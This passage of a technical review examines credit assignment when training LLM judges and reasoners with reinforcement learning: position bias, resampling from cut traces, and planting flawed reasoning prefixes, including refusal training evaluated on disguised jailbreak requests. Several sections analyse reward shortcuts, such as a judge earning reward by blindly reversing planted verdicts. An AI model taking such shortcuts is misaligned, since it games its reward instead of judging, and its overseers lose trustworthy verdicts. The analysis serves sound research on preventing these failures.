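Whitehouse and colleagues use the swap more simply in J1, with a consistency reward that the judge gets only when it is right in both orders. Unlike the joint average, this changes which verdicts are rewarded. Suppose each rollout of the leaning judge above is matched with one from the other order. A correct verdict is then rewarded only 4 times in 16 when the better answer comes first, because its partner is usually wrong, but 14 times in 16 when the better answer comes second. Most of the credit therefore goes to the order that the judge usually gets wrong. But a judge that always picks the first answer gets 0 for every verdict, so it again learns nothing.

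The results resemble J4R's. On PPE's questions with known answers, training on both orders without the consistency reward left 36.8% of verdicts flipping with the order, and adding the reward cut this to 28.7%. The share of verdicts correct in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but accuracy in each order stayed at 58% to 59%. On JudgeBench, flips fell only from 27.7% to 26.0%. Accuracy there still differed by about 12 points between the two orders, though the more accurate order had switched.

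Whitehouse and colleagues did better on this measure with a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately. Their 8-billion-parameter version ranked 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs correctly and tied on 8.0%, while the best pairwise judge of that size ranked 45.4% correctly. With 70 billion parameters, both kinds scored 60.0%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that pointwise judges can still be affected by the order of the items in a scoring rubric, which can change which answer ranks first. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by one of the paper's measures, this happened in 21% to 38% of cases. EIS-GRPO could in principle treat different rubric orders as equivalent, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on pairs.

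### Changing other parts of the input

A program can swap the order of two answers without altering either one, but other irrelevant features are harder to change. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote the worse answer to add features such as invented citations, confident wording or attractive formatting, and rewrote the better answer to remove them. The paper's benchmark covers 12 biases, including position, and measures the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share was 26.9%. Ordinary training with GRPO reduced it to 20.7%, and training that included biased examples reduced it to 10.8%.

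In those examples, the suspicious feature, such as citations or confident wording, usually belongs to the worse answer, so a judge can earn reward by treating it as a sign of a bad answer. The trained judge seems to have done this to some extent. It was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs but only 72.1% of the originals, although the alterations were meant to mislead it. A judge that had learned to ignore the alterations should have scored about the same on both.

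Swapping the order avoids this problem, because each answer appears first exactly half the time. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to false claims of consensus, such as "90% of people choose A". In their training data, the claim supports the right answer half the time and a wrong one half the time, so following it gains nothing on average. They tested this on exam questions with two options, not on judging other models' answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on these claims also became less sensitive to position, but a large effect remained. Its accuracy when the correct option came second rose from 41% to 63%, compared with 88% when it came first.

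### Where in the trace the bias acts

Swapping the answers shows that a reward depended on their order, but not which tokens caused this. A judge might read the first answer charitably and hold the second to a stricter standard, or it might compare both fairly and then pick the first anyway. EIS-GRPO gives every token in the trace the same advantage in either case, so when the verdict is penalized for bias, the tokens of a fair comparison are penalized too.

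The trace may not mention the order. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes how to check for this kind of omission with other cues, by labeling one answer as written by an expert or as dating from 1950, then seeing whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's stated reasons mention the label. If the verdict changes but the reasons don't mention the label, the trace never openly states the bias, and finding where it entered would require changing the judge's reasoning at particular points while keeping the answers and their order the same.

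## Cutting the reasoning at one step and resampling the rest

To find where a judge's reasoning trace went wrong, one can keep the request and the answers fixed, cut the trace before and after a step, and sample several continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the correct verdict estimates the value of each prefix, and the value after the step minus the value before it estimates the step's credit.

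Here is an invented trace from a judge comparing two answers to a question about loan repayments. The correct verdict is A, but the judge chooses B.

| What the judge writes | Prefix value afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.55 | |
| Lists the criteria | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Checks A's calculation and finds it correct | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Misreads B as including a fee that B left out | 0.30 | −0.55 |
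| Gives the verdict: B | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The credits again sum to the reward minus the starting value, 0 − 0.55 = −0.55. If the group's average reward were also 0.55, GRPO would give every token in this trace an advantage of −1.11, so it would discourage checking the calculation as strongly as misreading B. The last row shows that the judge still had a 30% chance of a correct verdict after the misreading, perhaps by rereading B, so part of the blame belongs to its failure to recover.

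The same procedure could locate position bias. A developer would cut traces written for both orders of the answers. If the prefix value before the first word is 0.90 when the better answer comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, the judge favors the first answer before it starts reasoning. If the gap appears only when the judge discusses the second answer, the developer would look for the cause in that discussion. But the main experiments with cutting and resampling use problem-solving models, not judges.

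### VinePPO

Reinforcement learning researchers had used this idea by 2015, but it requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which few environments allowed. With a language model, this only requires feeding in the partial text again. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward. It replaces the network's predictions with the average reward of nine continuations from each step, but does not train on those continuations. Every token in a step gets that step's credit.

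The tests of VinePPO used school and competition mathematics problems and models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Because of the extra sampling, each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

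PPO uses a value network to judge intermediate steps, but the network did this poorly. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network gave the highest value to the best one little more often than chance for most of training.

VinePPO also reached higher accuracy than GRPO. Both used eight rollouts per question, but VinePPO added nine continuations for every step. The comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would have done as well with much larger groups and the same computation.

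Zhang warns that this approach can add noise to the estimates, because feeding the text back in does not restore the exact internal state the model had when it first wrote it. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by running nominally identical branches several times. The problem is probably smaller for a judge than for an agent that browses the web, because a judge has no outside environment to restore.

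### What the estimates cost

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so the standard error of an estimated prefix value V from K continuations is:

standard error = √(V(1 − V) / K)

The standard error of an estimate of V is largest at V = 0.5, where 16 continuations give √(0.25/16) = 0.125. A step's credit is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error can reach 0.125 × √2 ≈ 0.18.

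In the loan example, 16 continuations per point would be enough to detect the misreading, whose credit of −0.55 is nearly four standard errors from zero, but far too few to tell whether listing the criteria helped. For a change of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the difference has to be 0.025. Near V = 0.5, this requires 2 × 0.25/K = 0.025², or K = 800 continuations per point. Eight such traces share a starting point and have three more cuts each, so a group has 25 points and would need 25 × 800 = 20,000 continuations, compared with the eight rollouts GRPO uses.

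Training needs far fewer continuations than the 800 required to diagnose one small step in one trace reliably. The estimates are unbiased even with one continuation per point, so their errors tend to cancel over many examples. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine continuations with the smaller model. Accuracy rose with each increase, but even one worked reasonably well.

Still, nine continuations may give less accurate estimates for a judge than they do in mathematics. Between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of a reference value computed from 256 continuations. That is possible only because many prefix values in mathematics are close to 0 or 1, where there is little noise. When a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, the prefix value is about 0.5. The closest estimates to 0.5 that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off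 by 0.056.

Much of the later work tries to use a fixed number of continuations more efficiently. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) branches where the next token is uncertain, and spreads the branches so that they don't all fall in one rollout or on neighbouring tokens. It had the highest average accuracy among the methods compared on five mathematics and five search benchmarks. *ForkGRPO* (2026) also branches at uncertain points, but in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It compares continuations from the same point, and credits each segment with the change in value between one branching point and the next. *BRIAR* (2026) describes a wider family of methods that arrange rollouts as a tree, so that several branches reuse the same prefix.

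Others avoid resampling during training. *TPPO* (2026) uses the second network again, with changes meant to train it better. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, do the resampling beforehand and use the results to train a model that scores prefixes. They had several small models attempt mathematics problems with and without a given prefix, and took the difference in success rates as the prefix's gain. Noise can hide small differences in gain, so they trained the scoring model to rank pairs of prefixes and discarded pairs without a clear enough ranking. Adding the scoring model's scores to GRPO raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 55.2% to 58.1%.

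### Choosing where to cut

If sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to cut where a different next step would make the most difference. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing the cut. Both sample solutions to a problem until one fails, cut the failed solution just before one of its steps, and sample four continuations from there. They also sample four new solutions from scratch, for a total of eight.

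Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the step to cut at randomly. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the model with the fact that its answer was wrong and has it give the number of the first faulty step. Training then applies GRPO's formula to each group of four separately. In the group that continues from the cut, only the tokens after the cut are updated, so the earlier steps get neither credit nor blame. The average reward of these four continuations roughly estimates the prefix value, and each continuation's advantage depends on how its reward compares with that average. Unlike VinePPO, both methods train on the continuations, but all the tokens in a continuation still share one advantage.

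The theory behind SRPO concerns an idealised version with a perfect test for whether a point is improvable, meaning that some next step would raise the expected reward by at least a threshold τ. Let p be the share of points that are improvable. Leaving out factors common to both cases, the theorem gives:

random cuts: 1/(τ²p²) samples, for a guaranteed improvement of τ²p²/8

cuts only at improvable points: 1/τ² samples, for a guaranteed improvement of τ²p/16

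Targeting therefore needs 1/p² times fewer samples, and its guarantee is 1/(2p) times as large. If one point in ten is improvable, it needs 100 times fewer samples and its guarantee is five times as large. If half of them are, it needs four times fewer samples and the guarantee is the same. The result covers a single update and does not show how well a model can replace the perfect test.

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, repeating each run with three random seeds. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and six for OLMo-3-7B, in a comparison that also included several other methods. Some of the results for Qwen were:

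| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

The largest gains are in physics and common sense, while accuracy on olympiad problems, the kind used in training, didn't improve. This is odd, because better credit for mathematical steps should have raised olympiad accuracy first. The scores also vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO in physics.

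The benefit of choosing the cut carefully seems to depend on the model. With Qwen, random cuts (RRPO) achieved most of SRPO's gain over GRPO on the last three benchmarks in the table. With OLMo, random cuts did worse than GRPO on all three, while SRPO did better. On common sense, for example, OLMo scored 72.3 with GRPO, 56.9 with RRPO and 74.8 with SRPO, although RRPO's score had a standard deviation of 25.7.

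In a separate experiment on programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster. The evaluation used the same 383 problems as training, but with different test cases.

### Can a model find its own first error?

SRPO's advantage over random cuts depends on how well the model finds its first mistake. Samanta and colleagues checked this in the programming experiment by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, mark the step where each failed solution went wrong. The solutions averaged about 17 steps. Roughly half of SRPO's cuts came at or before the marked step, leaving a prefix without the error. The rest came too late, so the continuations started from a prefix that contained the mistake.

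At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases with a clean prefix and 16.3% of cases with a faulty one. So the location of the cut matters, but leaving a clean prefix half the time is not impressive, because a cut before the first step always leaves one, and cutting somewhere before the error is easier than finding it exactly. Most groups of continuations also provided no training signal because all four had the same outcome, usually failure. This happened in 65% to 88% of groups, depending on the stage of training, compared with 31% to 66% of the groups that started from scratch.

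*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as a series of separate steps, and that stronger models do so more precisely. Resampling from the last correct step gave a 20–40% improvement over ordinary reasoning. But in that test a perfect checker told the model whether its answer was wrong. SRPO gives the model the same information. An error is much easier to find when the model knows there is one, which a model in use normally won't.

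### Replacing the faulty step

A model that continues from the point where it made a mistake may well repeat it. To avoid this, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT* (Intervention Training), show the model its failed solution to a mathematics problem along with a correct reference solution, usually written by a person. The model compares the two, identifies its first error and proposes a single step to replace it. It then continues from the replacement without seeing the reference. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer.

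The test used 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. A problem counted as solved if at least one continuation reached the correct answer.

| Where the model continues from | Problems solved, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 31 |
| Those steps and the original faulty step | 29 |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference | 47 |
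| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference | 80 |

The replacement clearly helps. The paper reports that it raised the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%, or 22-fold, but 0.07% is too low to match the table. The paper describes 32 continuations per problem, so solving 29 problems requires a success rate of at least 0.27%. That would make the increase about sixfold at most.

Cutting just before the error and resampling, by contrast, solved only two more problems than leaving the error in. In terms of prefix value, the error gets almost no credit, because the problems were so hard that the model was nearly certain to fail both before and after the mistake. Resampling can only find errors that substantially lower the model's chance of success, so it can miss a step that is plainly wrong.

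Much of the gain seems to come from the reference solution. Without it, the replacement solved 47 problems, compared with 80 with it and 31 from resampling alone. The reference may help the model find the error, or it may supply an idea that the model would never have had, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Yang and colleagues collected 1,076 problems where a replacement had led to at least one correct answer in 32 continuations. They trained the model to imitate the correct steps followed by the replacement, but not the rest of the solution, and then applied ordinary GRPO. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after imitating text that stopped at the replacement, but only 111 after imitating complete solutions.

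On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the untrained model scored 11.7%. GRPO alone raised this to 23.5%, and InT followed by GRPO raised it to 25.6%, so most of the paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points comes from GRPO. Across the paper's benchmarks, InT followed by GRPO averaged 33.7 and GRPO alone averaged 28.3, but these averages include the training problems. On the four test sets, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0, respectively.

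Correcting a single step worked better than having the model rewrite the whole solution, which averaged 28.7 on the same four sets. This supports the idea that a local correction is easier to learn from, at least in mathematics with reference solutions.

### Using a solver's steps to train a judge

Resampling has also helped to train a judge, but the researchers resampled the reasoning of the model being judged. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to decide whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. To label each step, they had the solver continue 16 times from the end of that step and counted the correct answers. The judge then read the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, wrote its own trace and gave a verdict of "positive" or "negative". Its reward was 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

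Several rules can turn success rates into labels. The simplest labels a step positive if any of the 16 continuations succeeds. Another divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and labels the step negative if the ratio is at or below a threshold such as 0.8. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.8 with the simplest rule, 60.5 with the ratio rule, and 61.9 with a third rule that combines the success rate with its change. Both rules that used the change in success rate therefore worked better than the one that only checked whether the solver could still succeed.

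These labels are noisy. Even if a step leaves the success rate at exactly 0.5, two sets of 16 continuations will produce a ratio of 0.8 or less about 28% of the time, which gives the step a negative label. The judge can still learn because it sees so many steps. Producing the labels took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

Xiong and colleagues compared StepWiser's score of 61.9 with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same kind of labels without reasoning, and with 43.9 for RL-TANGO, an earlier judge trained only on whether it judged the whole solution correctly. They concluded that labels for individual steps are much more useful than outcomes alone. A later result from Fan and colleagues weakens that conclusion, because their judge reached 85.2 on the same benchmark without step labels. But that judge scored nearly as high as the fully trained StepWiser even before Fan and colleagues trained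 it, so the two results aren't a direct comparison of the methods.

StepWiser also leaves the judge's own credit assignment problem unsolved. The labels show which of the solver's steps were good, but GRPO gives every token of the judge's trace the same advantage. Early in the project, the judge often gave the same verdict in all four of its rollouts, which made their advantages zero, and learning stalled after about 200 updates. The researchers had to loosen GRPO's clipping rule to keep the verdicts varied.

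### Resampling a judge's own trace

Much of this method would work on a judge without changes. A developer can cut a judge's trace anywhere, the continuations are short, and labelled data provides a reward of 1 or 0 for each verdict. But the results are hard to interpret, because a judge choosing between two verdicts can easily be right by luck.

If the reasoning before an SRPO-style cut doesn't help the judge, so that each continuation is a coin flip, at least one of the four continuations will still be correct 94% of the time. A success among the four would therefore mean very little, whereas on the programming problems it was a sign that the remaining prefix was worth continuing from. A solver that continues from a prefix that doesn't help usually fails all four times, which produces no update. The judge would get a mixture of right and wrong verdicts in 87.5% of groups, and each of those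 groups would produce an update based on chance. These updates cancel out on average, but they add noise to training.

A judge that guesses would also get almost any replacement step through the filter that Yang and colleagues used for their training data, because it would almost always reach at least one correct verdict in 32 attempts. The first labelling rule in StepWiser would have the same problem, since 16 coin-flip verdicts would all be wrong only once in 65,536 tries. A developer training a judge needs to compare success rates instead. Confirming at two standard errors that a replacement raised the chance of a correct verdict from 0.50 to 0.60 would take about 200 continuations with the replacement and another 200 with the original step.

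Asking a judge to find its own error is also riskier than asking a model to find its error in a mathematics problem. Telling a model that its mathematical answer is wrong, as SRPO does, doesn't reveal the right answer, but telling a pairwise judge that its verdict of B was wrong reveals that the answer is A. The judge can then pick a step as the error because it favoured B, even if that step was sound. The continuations would still be rewarded correctly, because they are sampled from the prefix without the label, but the cut could easily be in the wrong place. Telling a judge that its score on a scale of 1 to 9 was wrong would reveal less about the right score.

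Some judging tasks have an equivalent of InT's reference solutions. If two answers respond to a mathematics problem, as in much of J4R's training data, a correct solution to that problem would help the judge see where it misjudged one of them. A choice between two poems or two pieces of advice usually comes with only a label. The judge may also have made no identifiable error, since it could describe both answers' strengths and weaknesses accurately and then weigh them differently from the person who supplied the label.

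That person may hold the minority opinion. If 60% of people would prefer A and 40% would prefer B, a single annotator will label B as better 40% of the time. In those cases, each sound observation that moves the judge towards A lowers its chance of matching the label and receives negative credit. Sampling more continuations would estimate that credit more precisely, but it would still penalize sound observations.

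SRPO and InT also give the model little practice at noticing errors it has already written. Both try to remove the faulty step before the model continues, so it mostly practises avoiding errors. In SRPO, the model gets to practise noticing them mainly when the cut comes too late. Teaching a judge to notice such errors calls for training that starts instead from reasoning that deliberately contains a mistake.

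## Starting the judge from altered reasoning: counterfactual prefixes

A developer can give a judge practice at noticing errors by writing one into its trace and letting it continue from there. In the loan example, the judge has checked A's calculation and is about to discuss B. The developer adds a sentence claiming that B includes a fee that it left out, then samples eight continuations. In some, the judge rereads B and withdraws the claim, while in others it builds on the claim and picks B. Training then updates the judge only on the text it wrote after the planted sentence.

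One could call this counterfactual prefix augmentation. That is a description of a procedure, not the name of an established method, and the closest experiments trained models to solve problems or to refuse harmful requests, not to judge other models' answers. For a judge, the steps would be:

1. Take the first part of the judge's trace on a labelled case.
2. Alter it, for example by adding a misread fact or a wrong preliminary verdict ("so far, B looks better"), or by replacing a faulty step with a sound version.
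3. Sample a group of continuations from the altered prefix, and reward each final verdict with 1 or 0.
4. Compute GRPO's advantages within that group, and update only the tokens after the prefix.

Some related methods train problem-solving models without a reward. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) has the model imitate continuations that recover from an erroneous prefix. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) puts a wrong step after several correct ones, then trains the model to prefer a correction over the step it would have written if it had missed the error.

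### Why a shared prefix sharpens credit

All the rollouts in a planted group start from the same text, so any difference in their rewards must come from what the judge wrote afterwards. Samanta and colleagues make this argument for their resets, and it applies equally to a prefix that a developer has altered.

Suppose half of a judge's ordinary traces read B correctly, with a prefix value of 0.85 at that point, and half misread it, with a prefix value of 0.30. The variance of the reward across all these traces is 0.244, and about 31% of it comes from the difference between the two prefix values. That difference is fixed before the rest of the trace is written, but in an ordinary group it still affects the advantage of every later token. Starting all the rollouts from the misreading removes it.

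The bigger benefit may be that the judge gets more practice at recovering from mistakes. If it misreads B in one rollout in 20 and recovers 30% of the time, ordinary groups of eight rollouts produce about one recovery per eight groups. A group of eight that starts from the misreading produces 2.4 on average. If three of the eight recover, each token in those continuations gets an advantage of +1.29, and each token in the other five gets −0.77.

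As with those resets, every token in a continuation still gets the same advantage, but that advantage applies to fewer tokens. In Samanta and colleagues' programming experiment, tokens in the continuations received a stronger training signal than tokens in full rollouts at 10 of 11 training steps. This is partly because their loss divides each rollout's update by the number of tokens it trains.

### Why the prefixes can't all be wrong

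If every planted verdict is wrong, a judge can earn full reward by reversing it, without reading either answer. More generally, if a share q of the planted verdicts is wrong, a judge that always reverses them is right with probability q:

| What the judge does | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverses the planted verdict | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Always keeps it | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
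| Ignores it and judges the answers with 75% accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When 80% of the planted verdicts are wrong (q = 0.8), a judge that always reverses them without checking beats this fairly good judge. GRPO would start training the judge toward this shortcut at an even lower q. If a judge reverses planted verdicts at random, groups whose planted verdict is wrong make reversal more likely, and groups whose planted verdict is right make it less likely by the same amount. The net effect on reversal is therefore proportional to 2q − 1, which is zero only when half of the planted verdicts are right.

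The trap is weaker when there are more possible verdicts. Hong and colleagues note that some judges can also declare a tie or choose among several degrees of preference, and rejecting one of five options still leaves four. A mathematics problem has far more possible answers, so a solver, unlike a pairwise judge, can safely train on only wrong prefixes.

The choice between refusing and answering a request is closer to a two-way verdict. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a method called RECAP to plant reasoning from another model. The planted text leans towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a model that always reversed it would always be right. They found that planting text in only half of the prompts worked best.

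In tests that planted text only for harmful requests, raising the share of prompts with planted text from 25% to 100% first improved safety and then reduced it. Larger shares also made the model less helpful with harmless requests. Peng and colleagues argue that safety fell because a model trained entirely on planted prompts never learns to start safe reasoning itself. One possible explanation for the loss of helpfulness is that the model partly learned to refuse whenever its reasoning leaned towards complying. Planting only sound reasoning was worse than planting none, apparently because the model could earn the reward by following it.

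Neither test mixed sound and unsound reasoning for the same kind of request, which is what a judge would need. Training an actual judge, StepWiser, provided some support for balancing the two. Xiong and colleagues found it essential to balance the right and wrong labels, because otherwise the judge could gain reward from knowing which label was more common.

Misread facts are harder to balance than preliminary verdicts, because a false claim can point towards the right verdict. When A is the better answer, there are four possibilities:

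| Planted reasoning | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| A true point in A's favor | Relying on it |
| A true criticism of A | Accepting it but still choosing A |
| A false point in B's favor | Withdrawing it |
| A false point in A's favor | Relying on it, despite the error |

A developer would probably want to leave out false points in A's favor, because training on them would reward the judge for missing an error. If true points in A's favor make up half of the remaining prefixes, the judge gains nothing by always following the planted reasoning or always opposing it. True criticisms of A also matter, because without them the judge could work out the verdict by checking the one planted claim, without comparing the answers as a whole.

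Even a balanced mixture fails if the planted errors look different from sound reasoning. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes useful instructions for having a model write flawed mathematical reasoning. The model keeps most of the original wording and style, inserts an error of a chosen type in one to four places, and updates later calculations to stay consistent. It avoids isolated contradictions and any hint that something is wrong. For a judge, the sound prefixes should be rewritten in a similar way, or signs of editing could reveal which prefixes contain errors.

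### What a model learns from wrong prefixes alone

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used only wrong prefixes to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They focused on problems that the model already solved nearly every time, from which it learns very little under ordinary GRPO.

They sampled 128 solutions to each problem and kept the 2,147 problems with one to seven failures. For each problem, they took a failed solution, cut it at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of its length, and measured how often the model reached the right answer from each cut. They trained from the cut where this success rate was closest to 50%, since rewards vary most at that rate.

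Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without prefixes gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, moderately difficult problems gave 44.0%. The exact cut point hardly mattered, since cutting every failed solution in half gave 44.3%.

Kim and colleagues then tested recovery on 131 questions from MATH-500, chosen because each of the five models they compared had given at least one right and one wrong answer to every question. For each question, a model continued 32 times from the first 10% to 90% of one of its own wrong answers. All the models did worse as the prefix got longer, but the two that had trained on failed prefixes declined more slowly. The researchers repeated the test with prefixes of right answers. These are the accuracies with no prefix and with the first 30% of an answer:

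| Training | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Right prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Same problems, no prefixes | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Moderately difficult problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failed prefixes, cut near 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failed prefixes, cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

The models trained on failed prefixes did much better than the untrained model after a wrong start, but worse after a right one. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, which is fair for their purpose, since accuracy without a prefix also improved. But much of the change looks like the models relying less on earlier reasoning in general. With cuts near 50% success, the trained model scored 8.6 points higher than the untrained one on wrong prefixes and 4.8 points lower on right ones. On a mixture of such prefixes, it would score higher overall only if more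 than 36% of them were wrong.

The same trade would lower the accuracy of a judge whose partial traces are sound three quarters of the time. The comparison is rough, because each model continued its own answers, but it gives a second reason to include sound prefixes in training. It also shows that measuring only recovery from wrong prefixes would miss half of the effect.

### Where to put the error

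The 50% rule does not suit a pairwise judge, since a judge that guesses is right 50% of the time. The rule would favor prefixes that leave the judge guessing and cases where the label is nearly arbitrary. A success rate well below 50% is more informative because it means the prefix is misleading the judge. At 30%, the standard deviation of the reward is still 92% of its maximum, so little training signal is lost.

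Some methods adjust the prefix during training. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, start from failed mathematics solutions and change how much of each one the model sees:

new share = old share + 0.2 × (success rate − 0.75)

If all 16 continuations succeed, the next prefix includes another 5% of the failed solution, up to half. With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% on five benchmarks. Always showing 20% of the failed solution gave about 40.1%, and ordinary GRPO gave 39.6%.

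*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) suggests why cutting at a fixed length can be a poor choice. In failed solutions to contest problems, the model's chance of recovering was high at early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. A fixed cut may come before that fall, when there is little to recover from, or long after it. Kim and colleagues found that half-length cuts work nearly as well, which is some evidence that this is not a major concern, at least for problems the model usually solves.

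### Whose errors to plant

A planted error may not resemble the errors a judge makes on its own, so the judge could learn to correct mistakes it would never make. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

In the DenoiseRL experiments, Xu and colleagues compared errors from a weaker outside model, errors from an earlier version of the trained model, and random tokens. The outside model's errors, which were less familiar to the trained model than its own, gave the best average, 42.2%, against 40.7% for the model's own earlier errors and 40.5% for random tokens. Random tokens contain no argument to correct but still achieved about a third of the outside errors' gain over GRPO, so some of the benefit may have come simply from making the start of the task harder.

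Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue for using an up-to-date set of the model's own errors. They train models to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. A separate guard model checks the reasoning as the model writes it. If it flags two tokens in a row as unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the prefix. Later rollouts start from stored prefixes whenever there are any, and new prefixes replace the oldest once the store is full. The program doesn't store new failures that began from a stored prefix, because storing them would let errors build on each other.

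The table shows the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses no planted reasoning.

| Model | DAPO | RECAP, fixed prefixes | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

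With Self-ReSET, the three models still helped with 96% to 98% of harmless requests on a test of excessive caution, so it did not achieve this by making them refuse everything. Its advantage was much smaller on the Llama model. Self-ReSET also differs from RECAP in who wrote the errors, how recent they are, and where the program cuts them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of these.

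The apparent conflict with DenoiseRL may be due in large part to how recent the errors are, because DenoiseRL collected all of the model's "own" errors before training. In a separate measurement with prefixes of fixed length, those errors lowered accuracy by an average of 14.9 points over the first 1,200 steps, compared with 6.9 for the outside model's errors. By the last 200 steps, the model had largely learned to handle its old mistakes, which lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the outside model's. Kim and colleagues similarly found that training for longer on the same failed prefixes brought no further improvement, but collecting new ones from the improved model raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%.

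A judge's own recent wrong traces therefore seem a sensible source of errors, but finding where to cut them is harder than in Self-ReSET. A guard model can recognise unsafe text without seeing what follows, whereas spotting a misread fact requires checking the trace against both answers, which is much of the judge's own task. A stronger model could do this, or a developer could estimate prefix values and look for a sharp drop.

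### Does the recovery carry over?

A judge might also learn to correct planted errors without getting better at catching natural ones. The refusal experiments give some reason for optimism. Peng and colleagues trained models with RECAP on errors from a 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time after RECAP, compared with 79.2% after DAPO. On WildJailbreak, where nothing was planted at test time, the figures were 88.8% and 72.9%. Accuracy on mathematics also held up, although the training planted no errors there.

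A model may do better on ordinary prompts because it makes fewer errors, not because it corrects them. To test self-correction more directly, Zhang and colleagues looked at responses where the guard had flagged the model's own, unplanted reasoning as unsafe. Models trained with Self-ReSET ended with a safe response considerably more often than those trained with DAPO or RECAP. Models found it much harder to recover from subtle errors, where the reasoning drifted gradually towards harm. Self-ReSET recovered in 23.5% of these cases with the Qwen-7B model and 37% with the Llama model, while the other methods reached 10.5% at most.

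A judge's natural mistakes are often gradual. It may give too much weight to tone, or read one answer slightly more charitably than the other, without writing anything clearly false. Training on invented fees and wrong dates might do little to correct these mistakes. A developer could test this by planting only misread facts in training, then checking whether the judge recovers when it has chosen poor criteria.

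### Starting from successful reasoning

Besides preventing blind reversal, sound prefixes can help models learn from problems that are otherwise too hard. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *Reuse your FLOPs*, with a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on these 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals.

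Llama's accuracy on the original problems, without prefixes, ended up 45 percentage points above the best alternative. To reach the same training accuracy, PrefixRL needed about half as much compute as imitating the correct solutions and then applying reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used to find those solutions. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as its own.

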